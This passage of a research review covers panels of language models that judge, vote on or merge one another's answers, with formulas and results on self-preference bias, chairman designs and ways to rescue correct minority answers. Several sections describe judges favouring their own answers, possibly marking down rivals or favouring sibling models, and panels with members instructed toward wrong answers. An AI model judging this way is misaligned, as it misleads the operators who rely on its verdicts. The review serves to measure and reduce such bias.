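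Removing a label such as "Claude" or "GPT" from an answer leaves its style unchanged. Models differ in how they organise an answer, how much they write, which phrases they use to express doubt and what kind of evidence they cite. Margalit and colleagues even told the judges to ignore writing style and not to guess the author.

In the fixed order, the model whose answer always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order. This figure may not apply to other models, because no other model came first in the fixed order. Shuffling the answers stops such an advantage from going to the same model every time, but it does not affect self-preference. In the medical study, correcting for the position of each answer left the average bias unchanged.

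### Discarding self-votes

Excluding members' judgements of their own answers is easy and removes the most direct form of the bias. Margalit and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with the average score from peers and 0.538 with the score each model gave itself.

This comparison exaggerates the harm done by self-preference because each peer score averages 11 judges, while each self-score comes from one. The self-scores also come from 12 judges who differ in strictness, so a harsh but accurate model gives itself a low score. A fairer test would compare each self-score with the score from a single other judge, after adjusting for strictness.

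How a program excludes self-votes also matters. In the example with four answers, deleting self-votes after the election does not help, and in 51.2 percent of cases it leaves no votes at all because all four members voted for themselves. If the program instead asks each member to choose among the other three answers, and members can recognise the best of those, the best answer overall always gets three of the four votes.

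When one member is much stronger than the others, it may be the only one that can identify its answer as correct, and the rule against self-votes then removes the only well-informed vote. The rule also fails to stop a member from marking down its rivals, as Margalit and colleagues point out, or from supporting a sibling model's answer. In a panel of copies of one model, all the judges share the author's style and many of its mistakes, so excluding the author hardly helps.

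### Changing the text or the judges

Hiding names does not remove a model's preference for its own style. To address this, a panel could have an outside model rewrite every answer in one style before the vote, so that no member sees its own phrasing. Chae and colleagues cite a paper by Mahbub and Feng (2026) on reducing self-preference by obscuring authorship. However, each rewrite requires another call and may drop a qualification or introduce an error. Rewriting also cannot stop a judge from approving a mistake that it would make itself.

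Changing what the judge is asked can also reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had four biased models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced β by 31.5 percent on average. Much of that reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent, and the other three must have improved by less than 20 percent on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Clearer criteria may not help much either, since removing the scoring criteria in the medical study left the bias about the same, at 1.26 places on 100 questions.

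Pooling judges from different families seems more effective. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of five image models, using weights fitted to human ratings. The preference for each model's own captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67 standard deviations under the pooled scores, compared with 1.05 to 3.03 when each model judged itself. The pooled scores agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone on one dataset and slightly less well on another. The judges favour different captions, so pooling partly cancels their preferences. It does not remove the tastes and mistakes that all the judges share.

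## Choosing or merging answers with judges, peer rankings and a chairman

A program can't tally essays, advice or research reports the way it tallies short answers, so a model has to rank the candidates or merge them into a new text.

### What selecting and merging can gain and lose

In selection, the user gets one candidate unchanged. The result can't be better than the best candidate, and anything useful in the other answers is lost. In synthesis, a model writes a new text from the candidates. It can use a date from one answer and a calculation from another, but it can also copy errors, drop good points or combine figures that refer to different years. *LLM-Blender* (2023), an early system, did both. It ranked the candidates by comparing them in pairs, then used a small model to merge the top few, on the theory that good answers have different strengths.

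Selection from a mixed panel is worthwhile only if the judge is good enough. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, put this as a formula. Let M be the average quality of all candidates, O the average quality of the best candidate for each question, and s the share of the gap between them that the judge captures. A judge that picks at random has s = 0 and a perfect one has s = 1. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

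$$Q = M + s\,(O - M)$$

If the best single model has an average quality of μ, the panel beats it only when

$$s > s^{*} = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

For example, with M = 60, O = 80 and μ = 70, the judge must capture at least half of the gap. A weak member that never gives the best answer lowers M, so the judge must capture a larger share of the gap.

A judge's scores may track quality well across many questions because the judge can tell which questions tend to get good answers, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, where choosing well depends almost entirely on recognising the first.

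### Peer scoring in shuffled triples

The members can do the judging themselves. In LLM-PeerReview, which Chen, Ji and colleagues presented in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), every model scores every answer, including its own. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid two problems with judges. Those that see one answer at a time tend to repeat the same score, and those that see several together tend to favour the first or the last (position bias).

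Their program shuffles the answers, treats the order as a circle and shows each judge three neighbours at a time. If the order is A, B, C, D, the triples are DAB, ABC, BCD and CDA. The judge then scores each triple again in reverse order. Each judge therefore gives every answer six scores, two when it is shown first, two in the middle and two last. If each position adds a fixed number of points to a score, every answer gains the same total and the bias cancels out.

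The program averages the six scores, then averages across the judges, and returns the answer with the highest result. A weighted version uses the Dawid–Skene method, which Kohli also tried. For each judge, the method estimates the probability $\pi_{mn}$ that the judge gives score n to an answer whose true score is m. It alternates between estimating the true scores from these probabilities and updating the probabilities from the estimated scores. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 therefore has little influence.

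Chen and colleagues tested a panel of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, two sets of math problems and AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. Its score is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini preferred to a reference answer.

| | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random member's answer | 68.4% | 81.2% | 52.2% | 15.2% | 54.2% |
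| Qwen2.5-7B, best model overall | 62.5% | 91.5% | 69.3% | 27.6% | 62.7% |
| Best single model on each test | 75.3% | 91.5% | 69.3% | 27.6% | 65.9% |
| Peer scores, averaged | 76.9% | 92.7% | 69.5% | 30.4% | 67.4% |
| Peer scores, weighted | 77.0% | 93.0% | 71.0% | 30.2% | 67.8% |

Peer scoring beat Qwen2.5 by 4.7 points, mostly because Qwen2.5 is poor at trivia. Using only the best model for each kind of question would have scored just 1.5 points lower than peer scoring, but an operator would need to know which model that was. Weighting the judges added only 0.4 points.

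Some of these models were much better at choosing answers than at producing them. Mistral-7B's own answers averaged 43.5 percent, but the answers it chose as the only judge averaged 64.7 percent. Llama 3.1-8B was the best single judge at 66.4 percent, one point below all four judging together.

On a sample of 200 questions per test, scoring answers in triples averaged 66.8 percent, compared with 59.7 percent for scoring them one at a time, but took about four times as much computing time. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of bias. It may also have come from using six scores, which break ties that a single score leaves. The judges had only three score levels on the mathematics problems, so many answers must have tied.

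### When average rank and first-place votes disagree

Judges can also rank the answers instead of scoring them, and then the result may depend on how the program adds up the rankings. Suppose five outside judges rank three reports:

| Judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

A wins a majority vote because it has three of the five first places. B wins by average rank, with (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ 5 = 1.6, compared with (3 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 5 = 1.8 for A and 2.6 for C.

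If C drops out, the average ranks become 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, and A wins by both methods, although no judge has changed the order in which it ranks A and B. A candidate too weak to win can therefore change which of the others wins, which matters when a designer adds cheap models to a panel. Comparing the answers two at a time avoids this, because A beats B by three judges to two whether or not C is there. But such comparisons can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

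Average rank suits advice or essays, where an answer that every judge finds good may be safer than one that divides them. It is less suitable when one answer is right and only a bare majority of judges recognise it, as judges 1 to 3 might.

Both methods measure which answers models prefer, and these may not be the correct ones. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Khan, 2026), five models ranked one another's anonymous answers and their own, with the order shuffled separately for each judge. On a scale where 5 is best, Claude's answers averaged 3.49 and Mistral's 2.33. Khan stresses that these scores don't measure correctness.

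### Combining a vote with a judge's ranking

When answers can be counted, a program can use the vote and the ranking together. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, using 81,390 pools of eight candidates drawn from 16,278 multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote all the candidates. In a separate call, it ranked the candidates in each pool by reading their explanations in random order, without seeing the chosen options.

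A random candidate was right 42.5 percent of the time, the majority or plurality answer 63.8 percent, and the judge's top choice 69.0 percent. The best results, between 70.8 and 71.0 percent, came from giving each candidate a weight that depends on its rank:

$$w_i = (k-i)^{t}$$

Here k is the number of candidates and i is a candidate's rank, starting from 0 for the best. The program adds up the weights of the candidates that gave each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. With t = 0, every candidate counts equally, so the rule is an ordinary vote. Higher values of t give the judge more influence.

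Suppose two of eight candidates give the right answer, the other six give the same wrong one, and the judge ranks the two right ones first and second. The right answer loses by 2 to 6 with t = 0 and by 15 to 21 with t = 1, but wins by 113 to 91 with t = 2. If only one candidate is right and the judge ranks it first, it loses to seven that agree on a wrong answer until t reaches 5, when the top rank outweighs the other seven combined. The best results came with t between 2 and 4, where the judge can overturn a majority, but usually only if more than one candidate gives the answer it prefers.

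How much the judge helped depended on the share of a question's samples that were right. When at least one sample but less than an eighth of them were right, the judge's top choice beat the vote by 6.0 points. Between one eighth and five eighths, it led by 7.9 points. Above five eighths, it did 3.2 points worse than the vote, because the majority was already reliable and the judge sometimes overruled it. The judge's lead also shrank as the number of candidates grew, from 13.5 points with two to no measurable lead with 14 or 16. The 13.5-point lead partly reflects a weak baseline, since a vote between two candidates is no better than picking one at random.

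The judge may be partly answering the questions itself, since the candidates' explanations helped it only a little. In a smaller test on pools where the right answer was outnumbered, it ranked a right candidate above a wrong one 68.4 percent of the time when it was given answers and explanations, and 65.4 percent when it was given only the answers. Swapping explanations between candidates, however, did a lot of harm.

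A vote among ordinary samples would probably have been harder to beat. To vary the explanations, Ji and colleagues asked the model to consider a different option in each sample before answering, which seems to have pulled some samples towards wrong options. With another model, Mimo v2.5 with its reasoning switched off, a vote among 16 samples was right 20.3 percent of the time, while the judge's top choice was right 57.7 percent of the time. The seven-point gain from the combined rule may therefore be larger than an operator would see with ordinary samples.

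### Mixture-of-Agents

Merging in layers goes back to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. The models in the first layer answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all those answers, with an instruction to write one better answer and to bear in mind that some of the material may be wrong. Its output goes to the following layer in the same way. In symbols, the n models $A_{i,1}, \dots, A_{i,n}$ of layer i turn their input $x_i$ into the next layer's input:

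$$x_{i+1} = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[A_{i,j}(x_i)\bigr] + x_1$$

The symbol ⊕ means placing the answers under the merging instruction, and "+ x₁" means attaching the original question. The last layer needs only one model, which acts as the chairman.

Wang and colleagues used six open models in three layers, with Qwen1.5-110B writing the final answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own, the system won 65.1 percent of comparisons. GPT-4o, then the leading model, won 57.5 percent. The best of the six models won 51.3 percent on its own, and Qwen1.5-110B alone won 43.9 percent. All these models are now obsolete.

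These percentages correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. The correction lowered the win rate of WizardLM, the best member, from 62.3 to 51.3 percent, and that of the system with GPT-4o writing the final answers from 78.7 to 65.7 percent. Merged answers tend to be long, so a comparison without such a correction can make merging look better than it is.

The win rate depended heavily on which model merged the answers. When the same six models supplied answers in a two-layer system, the win rate was 61.3 percent with Qwen1.5-110B merging them and 41.5 percent with DBRX, the weakest at merging. WizardLM supplied the best answers for Qwen to merge but ranked only third at merging. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) later questioned whether mixing different models helps.

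### Which does better

Wang and colleagues also had Qwen1.5-110B pick the best of the six answers instead of merging them, and merging did much better. Maryanskyy and colleagues found the reverse on 42 open-ended tasks, such as debugging code or writing a policy brief. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. Then three judge models picked one, the three models that had written the answers voted for one, or Claude Sonnet merged all three. The table shows how often the result beat a single answer from Claude Opus, with a tie counting as half a win.

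| | Original three judges | Two independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges pick an answer | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Authors vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet merges | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The first column is biased toward selection because the judges who picked the answers also graded them. Selection was still well ahead when other judges graded the answers. The size of its lead is less certain because the original judges barely agreed about the selected answers. Their average agreement was 0.095 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One preferred the selected answer 96 percent of the time and another 60 percent.

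The comparison also puts merging at a disadvantage because Sonnet, which wrote the merged text, is a less capable model than Opus, which wrote the competing text. Maryanskyy and colleagues did not test Sonnet writing alone, so the poor result may reflect Sonnet's ability more than the merging method. Their conclusion that merging destroys the value of a varied panel is stronger than this experiment supports. In the earlier study, the merging model was stronger than most of the models whose answers it merged.

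### What a merging model does with right and wrong candidates

The effect of merging is easier to see on questions with known answers. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave Qwen3-4B sets of four solutions to competition mathematics problems, all written by the same model. Qwen3-4B then wrote a new solution and, for comparison, also solved each problem without seeing any candidates.

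| Right candidates out of four | Merging | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, merging sometimes still produced the right answer. But the model did better with a fresh attempt, made without seeing any candidates, so these successes are weak evidence that it can combine flawed solutions into a correct one. With several right candidates, merging beat a fresh attempt but did no better than a vote, which takes no extra compute. Merging looked most promising when only one candidate was right, though its lead over a fresh attempt was not statistically significant. The test covered only 60 problems, and larger models may behave differently.

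Wrong candidates may lower accuracy partly because the merging model does less work of its own. When all four candidates were wrong, it wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 in a fresh attempt. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points, so the wrong answers themselves may not be the main cause.

A chairman that sees only the candidate answers also depends on what those answers include. Kim tested this with questions that require several source documents. On one benchmark, the chairman was right 65.6 percent of the time with only the documents, 47.2 percent with only the candidate answers, and 65.7 percent with both. On another, the figures were 91.0, 74.7 and 80.7 percent, so adding the candidate answers to the documents lowered accuracy. A chairman should at least get the same sources as the panel.

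### A council on 100 research tasks

Wu and colleagues ran the fullest test of merging on long answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered 100 research questions from memory, on subjects from finance to law. An analyst then took notes on their answers, and a writer worked from the notes. Grok 4.6 filled both roles. The study compared this method with one-step merging, in which Grok wrote the answer directly from the three candidates.

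An answer's total combines the 0-to-4 scores $s_j$ from the judge, DeepSeek Flash, with the criteria's weights $w_j$, which are negative for faults:

$$S = 100\;\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{4\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

so an answer that fully meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 100.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best candidate for each task, chosen afterwards | 72.35 |
| Council | 70.98 |
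| Claude Opus 5 | 70.52 |
| One-step merging | 69.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.65 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |

The council scored well above two of its members but only 0.47 points above Claude, with a 95 percent interval from −0.69 to 1.61. The council and Claude each won 49 tasks and tied on two. A perfect selector, which only picks the best candidate answer, would have scored about 1.4 points above the council, although no real judge could match it. But Grok, the chairman, scored only 50 by itself, so a chairman can write a far better answer from good candidates than it would alone.

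The council beat one-step merging by 1.87 points (interval 0.33 to 3.48), but this lead may be unrelated to the notes. Grok's server returns a label for the model version that answered. All the council's answers carried one label, but 32 of the one-step answers carried another. On the 68 tasks where the labels matched, one-step merging led by 1.69 points (interval 0.62 to 2.80). The overall average implies that the council led by about 9.4 points on the other 32 tasks, of which it won 29. Wu and colleagues made this split after the fact, and they caution that a different label may not mean the model itself changed. Still, a different version of Grok is a simpler explanation for the gap than a better method. The council also used three times as many output tokens for merging.

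### The limits of one automated grader

All of these scores come from one judge model. Wu and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade 30 of the tasks. The two graders' scores for the same answer differed by 3.5 points on average, more than the council's lead over Claude or over one-step merging. In only 60 percent of tasks did they agree on whether the council or Claude had done better. Both scored the council far above Grok alone, so one grader's scores are reliable enough to establish a 20-point gap, but hardly a half-point gap.

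The published intervals show how much the average might change with other tasks, assuming the grader is right, so they don't include this kind of error.

The grader also checks each answer against a list of criteria, not against the facts, so a false claim that matches a criterion could earn full marks. One task was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. In its notes, Grok rejected any ranking of insurers that did not compare the wording of their policies, and the final answer gave conditional advice instead. The grader gave that answer 1 out of 4 on the criterion for ranking insurers, while two of the candidates got 3. The caution may have been justified, but the score doesn't measure that.

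### Points that only one candidate made

A chairman can lose a correct point by treating its absence from the other candidate answers as a reason to doubt it, cutting it to save space, or stating it too vaguely to be useful. Wu and colleagues measured the combined effect by counting how many criteria the final answer still met.

| Candidates that met the criterion | Criteria | Kept by the council | Kept by one-step merging |
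|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |

The council lost 205 of the 419 points that only one candidate had made, even though Grok was instructed to keep useful unique contributions. Borderline scores may explain some of these losses, but they are not the main reason. When Wu and colleagues raised the score needed to meet a criterion from 3 to 4, the council still kept only 54.9 percent of the points made by a single candidate. The council added almost nothing of its own, meeting 2.3 percent of the criteria that every candidate had missed.

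Similar losses occur when answers are either right or wrong. Ji and colleagues had five copies of DeepSeek answer medical questions, then revise their answers after reading each other's. A judge read both rounds and decided on a final answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one copy had answered correctly, the system returned the popular error 73 percent of the time. The figure was 60 percent in another version, where the judge read a list of evidence that did not show how many copies backed each answer. Hiding the counts may explain part of the difference, but that version also skipped the round of revision. Kim found more direct evidence that repetition matters, as changing only how often each answer appeared among the candidates changed the chairman's accuracy by 8 points.

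### A chairman that is also a candidate

A chairman may also favour its own answer, since judges show self-preference when they rank answers. Common designs allow this. In *EdgeJury*, the chairman runs on the same model as the strongest candidate writer. In Karpathy's council, the chairman can see which model wrote each answer.

No published experiment seems to have measured this directly. The study by Wu and colleagues can't show it, because Grok wrote none of the candidates, and neither can the one by Maryanskyy and colleagues, where Sonnet merged answers by other models. A test could give the same candidates to several chairmen, each of which had written one of them. Let $K_{kj}$ be the share of the correct points found only in candidate j that chairman k keeps. With J chairmen, the favouritism of chairman j is

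$$F_j = K_{jj} - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} K_{kj}$$

This test compares how much of an answer its author keeps when acting as chairman with how much other chairmen keep of the same answer, so keeping more of an answer because it is better does not count as favouritism. The same comparison for incorrect points would show whether a chairman also keeps more of its own mistakes than other chairmen do. Until someone runs such a test, an operator can avoid the problem by choosing a chairman that wrote none of the candidates, provided it can merge them well enough.

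## Ways to rescue a correct minority answer

A panel often has the right answer among its candidates but still returns a wrong one. A program could rescue some of these right answers by overturning the majority, but it can't identify wrong majorities with certainty, so it will also overturn some correct ones.

### When overturning a majority helps

On a two-option question, overturning the vote either rescues a right answer or breaks one. If a rule overturns n votes and a share q of them are rescues, the number of right answers changes by

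$$n\,[\,q-(1-q)\,] = n(2q-1)$$

The share q is the rule's precision, and it has to exceed one half for the rule to add right answers. With a precision of 81.2 percent, 100 overturned votes give about 81 rescues and 19 breakages, a gain of 62 right answers. With 42.7 percent, they give about 43 rescues and 57 breakages, a loss of 15. On questions with more than two options, a rule may also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't change the number of right answers. Rescues then only have to outnumber breakages.

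Such precision is hard to reach because most majorities are right. Suppose the minority is right in a share π of split votes and the majority in the rest. A rule that overturns a share r of the wrong majorities and a share b of the right ones helps only if

$$\pi r > (1-\pi)\,b$$

If the minority is right in a quarter of split votes, a rule for overturning the majority improves accuracy only if it is more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong majority as a right one.

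Judges also have the most trouble recognising right answers when few candidates are right. Ji and colleagues rescued many outnumbered right answers by combining answer counts with judge rankings. But on the questions with the fewest right candidates, their judge ranked a right candidate above a wrong one less than half the time. The judge was still less reliable on questions that usually produce few right answers when every set it saw had two right candidates and six wrong ones, so the number of right answers in the set can't be the only cause. Those questions probably also produce convincing wrong answers.

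Hiding names and discarding self-votes can remove some bias from a vote, but a rescue needs some further sign of which answer is right.

### Reading how the members argued

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked in the debate transcript for signs that the minority was right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with a different role, answered independently and then debated for two rounds, stating each time whether they had changed their position and why. Of 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, 686 ended in a 2–1 split, and the minority was right in 175 of those. Choosing the minority answer in all 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 percent.

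For each split, a program computes 22 features. Ten describe the argument, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it raised new points, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. Four describe the votes, including the number of different answers at the start and end. GPT-4o supplies the other eight without seeing the correct answer. It scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 and notes, for example, whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic.

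LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, uses the features to estimate the probability that the minority is right. It learns from splits with known answers and predicts on splits left out of training. The program overturns the majority when the probability exceeds a threshold. For each benchmark, He and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest net gain while preserving at least 95 percent of correct majorities.

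| Rule | Rescues | Breakages | Precision | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 |
| Trained program | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 |

GPT-4o rescued more correct minority answers than the trained program did, but it also overturned too many correct majorities. It reversed 40 percent of the wrong majorities and 18 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 2.2, which is below the 2.9 this panel required. The trained program reversed 22 percent of the wrong majorities and 1.8 percent of the right ones, a ratio of about 12.7.

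He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters, but their results suggest a simpler cause. The trained program had learned how rarely the minority is right, and its threshold let it act only on the clearest cases. When they applied a threshold to GPT-4o's scores for the two sides' reasoning, those scores alone produced seven rescues and three breakages. A fairer comparison would have used a judge that reported a probability and acted only above a tuned threshold.

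The gain of 1.71 points is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same questions on which they measured the gain. That also makes a gain on all six benchmarks less impressive, since a threshold high enough to overturn no votes can't lower the score. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the program overturned only one vote. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks, which they also chose after seeing the results, gave a gain of 1.08 points.

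The number of breakages may also be too high. The table counts the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong, but both sides can be wrong when there are more than two options. If the majority had been right in all 511, unanimous panels would have been right 74.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than the majority in a split vote. Any overcount would affect GPT-4o more than the other selective rule, because GPT-4o overturned more votes.

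The program adds information about how members behaved, which a vote count ignores. The ten features of the argument added 1.25 points even without GPT-4o's assessments. But the method only works if members still disagree after the debate, and in Shu's panel of code judges nearly all disagreement disappeared after one round. It also needs a few hundred splits with known answers. The debaters were small, inexpensive models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

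### Checking sources before choosing

The transcript contains only what the panel's members supply. In the experiment behind Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), the program also used outside evidence. Five small models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters each, wrote their own search queries and received five passages from Wikipedia or research abstracts. Each model then answered and cited up to three passages.

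Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, checked the citations. Given one sentence stating an answer and one cited passage, it reported whether the passage supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither. A fixed rule then started with the answer that had the most votes and replaced it with another only if a cited passage supported the replacement.

On 1,000 questions, accuracy rose from 77.1 percent with a plain vote to 85.0 percent with the rule. All the changes came from the 526 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. The rule corrected 91 wrong answers and replaced 12 correct ones with wrong ones, a precision of 88 percent. Part of the gain may come from ties, which the plain vote broke at random and the rule broke in a fixed way.

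The rule still failed Grainulation's preset safety test, which allowed it to turn at most 5 percent of right results wrong. It turned 12 of 376 wrong, or 3.2 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 5.5 percent.

A supported answer can still be false, because the check compares the answer with the passage but doesn't test whether the passage is true. In Grainulation's example, a passage that calls Sydney the capital of Australia supports the answer "Sydney", although the capital is Canberra. A passage may also be out of date, or the checker may misread it. A formal proof shows that the rule can replace a right answer with a wrong one only if some check backed the wrong answer. An operator can therefore look for the cause of such an error in the checks that backed the wrong answer, but the proof doesn't prevent the error.

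When Grainulation removed the cited passages or replaced them with unrelated text, 76 of the 91 fixes disappeared, so the passages did matter. Even with the right passage, Sonnet may still have relied partly on its own knowledge.

Grainulation then revised the rule to keep the leading answer whenever a source already supported it. With five different models, the new rule fixed 73 results and broke 3 of 400, which passed the test. But Grainulation had designed the revision after seeing the first results and tested it on the same questions. The second test therefore shows that the rule works with other models, but not that it works on new questions.

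Sonnet picked the right answer on 93.9 percent of the 526 mixed questions when it saw all the answers and passages and chose directly, compared with 86.5 percent for the original rule. Choosing directly also cost less, at 1.4 cents per question instead of 2.1. The rule's advantage is that an operator can trace each decision to a passage and try another rule on the saved checks without calling a model again. The checker was the only strong model in the experiment, so the results don't show whether source checks would help a panel of strong models.

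### Regulating who reads whom

A debate can also protect a minority before the final vote by limiting what its members read. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a controller called DEAR to do this. After each round, a program measures how similar each pair of members' conclusions and reasoning are, and averages the two into a score $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. For a panel of V members, it then calculates what the paper calls member i's uncertainty:

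$$u_i=\frac{V}{V+\sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}}$$

Suppose two of three members agree, with a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.6 with the third. The first two each have an uncertainty of 3/4.5 = 0.67, and the third has 3/4.2 = 0.71. This uncertainty therefore measures how much a member differs from the others, regardless of who is right.

A small neural network uses these scores to select which answers each member reads in the next round. A second network sets how random each member's next answer is. Both networks learn by trial and error from a reward for correct final answers, while the language models stay unchanged.

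In one example, the members had to use a formula with the factor 1/(4π)⁶ to work out how many loops a particle physics diagram contained. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One member answered three and the other two answered six. The controller hid the other answers from the correct member, which checked its work and kept its answer. The other two read all the answers. One of them worked out the factor for each loop and changed its answer to three, and the other did so a round later.

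With three copies of Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3 percent on four mathematical benchmarks, compared with 65.2 for voting and 65.3 for ordinary debate. On four sets of exam and factual questions, it averaged 73.7 percent, compared with 68.2 for voting and 65.5 for ordinary debate. It used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, but more than twice as many as voting.

Members with a correct minority answer also gave it up less often. On competition mathematics, they switched to the wrong majority answer 18.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.4 percent in ordinary debate. Members with a wrong minority answer switched to the correct majority answer more often, 82.5 percent of the time compared with 73.9 percent. There was no control in which members answered again without debate, so these rates don't separate conformity from other reasons for changing an answer.

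DEAR adds experience of which reading patterns tended to give good results, but no new evidence about the question. Wu, Song and colleagues tested it on stronger models. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it beat ordinary debate by 13 points on mathematics and 7 on other questions. With a mixed panel of DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it got two more of 30 competition problems right and four to six more of 100 questions on each of three other tests. These samples are small, and neither comparison includes a plain vote, which is often as good as ordinary debate.

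In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), panel members take turns extending one unfinished piece of reasoning, so a correct minority can insert a correction before any answer exists. This substantially improved accuracy when most members had instructions favouring the same wrong answer. When only a minority had such instructions, average accuracy stayed about the same, so the method seems most useful when most of the panel is corrupted.

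### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues changed both the answers that start a debate and the information the models exchange. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B.

To make the starting answers more varied, a program samples ten and picks five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised coverage, the share of questions with a correct answer among the starting ones, from 79.2 to 91.0 percent with Qwen and from 74.2 to 90.3 percent with Llama. The Qwen gain is hard to explain because the selected sets had on average only 0.16 more distinct answers per question, and nearly three quarters of those extra answers would have to be correct to produce it.

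Picking for variety also discards information about how common each answer was, which helps minority answers but weakens a majority that may be right. If seven of ten samples give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, a debate that starts with five varied answers has two right and three wrong. The right answer's share drops from 70 to 40 percent.

For the second change, each member states its confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer. Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained them with a reward based on the logarithm of the stated confidence. If a member is right with probability p and states a confidence w, rescaled to between 0 and 1, its expected reward is proportional to

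$$p\ln w+(1-p)\ln(1-w)$$

which is highest when w = p. A member that is right 60 percent of the time expects −0.67 if it states 0.6 and −0.98 if it states 0.9, so overconfidence costs it reward. The training also rewards right answers after reading the others' answers and confidence, which teaches members to use these numbers.

These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

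| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Starting from varied answers put debate only 0.6 and 1.0 points ahead of the vote. It also used ten samples, so a vote over all ten would have been a better comparison. Confidence training helped more, but some of that gain may come from the extra training itself. Zhu and colleagues checked this with models that started from the same varied answers but were trained only to pick the best one. These averaged 74.0 percent with Qwen and 70.0 percent with Llama, so confidence seems to account for about two points with Qwen and one with Llama.

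Sampling ten answers adds candidates that a panel of five might have missed, and asking members to state their confidence adds their estimates of their own reliability. Those estimates can help a lone member with the right answer only if that member is more confident than the others on that question. Both models are small, and Zhu and colleagues did not test mixed panels.

### Debating only when it is likely to help

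Another way to avoid overturning correct answers is to debate only some questions. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025), one model answers the question, argues against its own answer, and then gives a final choice with confidence scores. A program extracts 41 features from the question and the response, such as the number of hedging words, the sentence structure and the stated confidence. A small neural network uses these features to determine whether to start a debate, in which one member defends the answer, another challenges it and a judge decides.

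Fan and colleagues trained the network on two sets of questions and tested it on six others, three of which included images. The panel used Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the table, rescues and breakages are relative to a single answer and are shares of all questions. All figures are averages over the six tests.

| | Rescues | Breakages | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | – | 81.1% | 1,324 |
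| Vote of five | – | – | 82.2% | 7,626 |
| Always debate | 10.0% | 6.4% | 84.7% | 5,701 |
| Debate when triggered | 6.6% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 2,053 |

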